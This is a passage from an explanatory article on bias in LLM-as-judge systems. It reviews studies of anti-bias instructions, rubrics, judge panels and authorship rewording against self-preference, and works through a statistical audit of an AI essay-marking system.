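Telling a model to disregard the author is easy, but the evidence that it works is poor. Most of that evidence comes from studies of hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), anti-bias instructions kept the differences between demographic groups below 2% for four open models when the prompt was simple. When the prompt also described a real company and its culture, differences in interview rates reached 15% for some combinations of model and instruction. The models' justifications never mentioned race or gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested five models on Japanese-style résumés and found that they still favoured women when told to disregard names and gender.

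Other results are mixed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites one study in which fairness instructions reduced disability bias and another in which they hid bias only at the surface. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites work in which appeals to authority raised judges' scores despite instructions to resist them. None of these studies measures how an instruction to ignore the file name would affect an essay grade, but a system that can add that instruction can usually delete the file name instead.

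### Rubrics and several judges

A rubric splits one overall judgement into smaller questions, so a general impression of the author has less influence. The best tests of rubrics examine self-preference in unlabelled text, so they provide only indirect evidence of how rubrics might change the effect of labels.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions that a program could check. Some concerned simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, and others asked whether a piece of code passed a given test. They measured

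*ratio = rate of wrongly passing own failures / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures*

where 1 means no self-preference. For the simple instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. For code, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests overall, so this is a ratio between small error rates, but its errors were heavily concentrated in its own code.

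To check whether GPT-5's code was simply harder to judge, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. The ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups. GPT-5 may still have repeated the mistake it had made when writing the code. Either way, a precise rubric did not make it a reliable judge of its own work. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100. Self-preference was still much weaker with rubrics than when the judge compared two answers directly.

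A judge that must compare answers can do so one criterion at a time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had four judges with high self-preference choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of the five criteria won. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but one model's fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%. Asking the judges to reason before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

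Using several judges helps when they have different biases. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Each judge favours its own family, but the other four can outvote it. Combining judges does not remove a bias they all share. All three of Popov's judges marked down documents with AI file names in the larger experiment, and averaging their scores would leave a penalty of 0.12 points, the same as Sonnet's alone. A panel would help more with Argon's preference for its own name and with label effects that vary by judge and document.

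### Rewriting text to hide its author

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to remove clues to authorship from the text itself. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, with the pair presented in both orders. The important cases were those in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

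Before the judgement, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Here are the results for four additional judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong: original / reworded (%) | Overall self-recognition: original / reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 / 33.5 | 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 / 32.2 | 67.0 / 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 / 31.4 | 76.2 / 72.9 |
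| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6 / 63.9 | 46.2 / 42.8 |

Replacing two words with synonyms improved every judge's verdicts, but three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The results also don't fit well with the idea that rewording works by stopping judges from recognising their own answers, because Mistral improved most despite rarely recognising its answers before the change.

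Rewording only the judge's answer does not appear to make that answer worse. Mahbub and Feng paid 30 people to compare 500 answers with their reworded versions, and found no difference in quality. The judges also reacted less to the same changes in other models' answers. But when the judge's original answer was right, rewording could make it lose a comparison it deserved to win. Across cases where the original answer was right and cases where it was wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, including a drop of 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

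Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased, instead of falling, after a more thorough rewrite in which the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Once the styles matched, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Rewriting can't hide which answer that is without changing the answer's content.

There may also have been less bias to remove than the method assumes. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their replacement test to the same reading benchmark, two of three judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. The third voted for its own 6.5 points more often.

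Rewriting essays can be acceptable when only the content counts, but an examiner who grades clarity or style needs the student's own words. For comparing models, Mahbub and Feng also recommend the simpler precaution of not letting a model judge its own answers.

### A short audit

When a university uses an LLM to mark essays, an auditor first reads some complete prompts from the live system to find out which labels reach the model. If file names do, the auditor might test the same essay under a student's name, "ChatGPT" and the standard name that would replace both. Testing a second wording of each label is also useful, because rewording the labels reduced their effect by about a third in Haverals and Martin's literary experiment.

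The auditor then takes 200 essays, half by people and half by AI, with many near the pass mark. The system scores each essay five times under each of the three names, using the normal upload route and instructions so that the input contains fewer signs of a test. This takes 3,000 calls. Popov paid $47.66 for nearly nine times as many, so cost is rarely a good reason to skip the audit.

For each essay, the auditor subtracts the mean score under "ChatGPT" from the mean under the student's name. Suppose these 200 differences have an average of 0.12 points and a standard deviation *s* of 0.40. The standard error is

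*SE = s / √n = 0.40 / √200 = 0.028*

and the 95% interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.028, or about 0.06 to 0.18. The calculation uses one difference per essay, because five scores of one essay say little about how the judge treats others. Separate averages for the human and AI essays would show whether the label affects both kinds equally.

The spread of 0.40 has two sources, which the auditor can separate:

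*s² = τ² + 2σ² / r*

Here *τ* is the real variation in the label effect between essays, *σ* is the variation between repeated scores of one essay under one label, and *r* is the number of repetitions. If *σ* is 0.3, the second term is 0.036, which leaves 0.124 for *τ²* and makes *τ* about 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, the "ChatGPT" label raises the score of more than a third of the essays, even though it lowers the average score. More repetitions would hardly improve the estimate. Scoring each essay 50 times would reduce the standard error from 0.028 to 0.025, while doubling the number of essays would reduce it to 0.020.

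The auditor counts changed decisions using only the first score under each label, because the live system scores each essay once. Suppose 14 essays pass only under the student's name and 4 pass only under "ChatGPT". Swapping the label then changes 18 decisions, or 9% (95% interval 6% to 14%), and 10 more essays pass under the student's name than under "ChatGPT", a difference of 5 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

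The auditor should report both the share of verdicts that changed and the net loss of correct verdicts, because the two can differ widely. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), biasing cues changed 15% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts on 4,504 comparisons, but the net loss of correct verdicts was 2%.

The auditor should have the system score identical prompts twice and subtract the number of decisions that change from the 18 changed decisions. If the audit finds no label effect, the auditor should also check that the system distinguishes clearly strong essays from clearly weak ones, which Alharbi's models hardly did with research papers.

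If the university then standardises its file names, the auditor can confirm that the label has gone without scoring the essays again, by uploading one essay under two names and comparing the complete prompts. If the prompts are identical, the file name can't affect the judge's score. To check for a bias towards AI prose, the auditor would need people to mark the same essays without knowing who wrote them.
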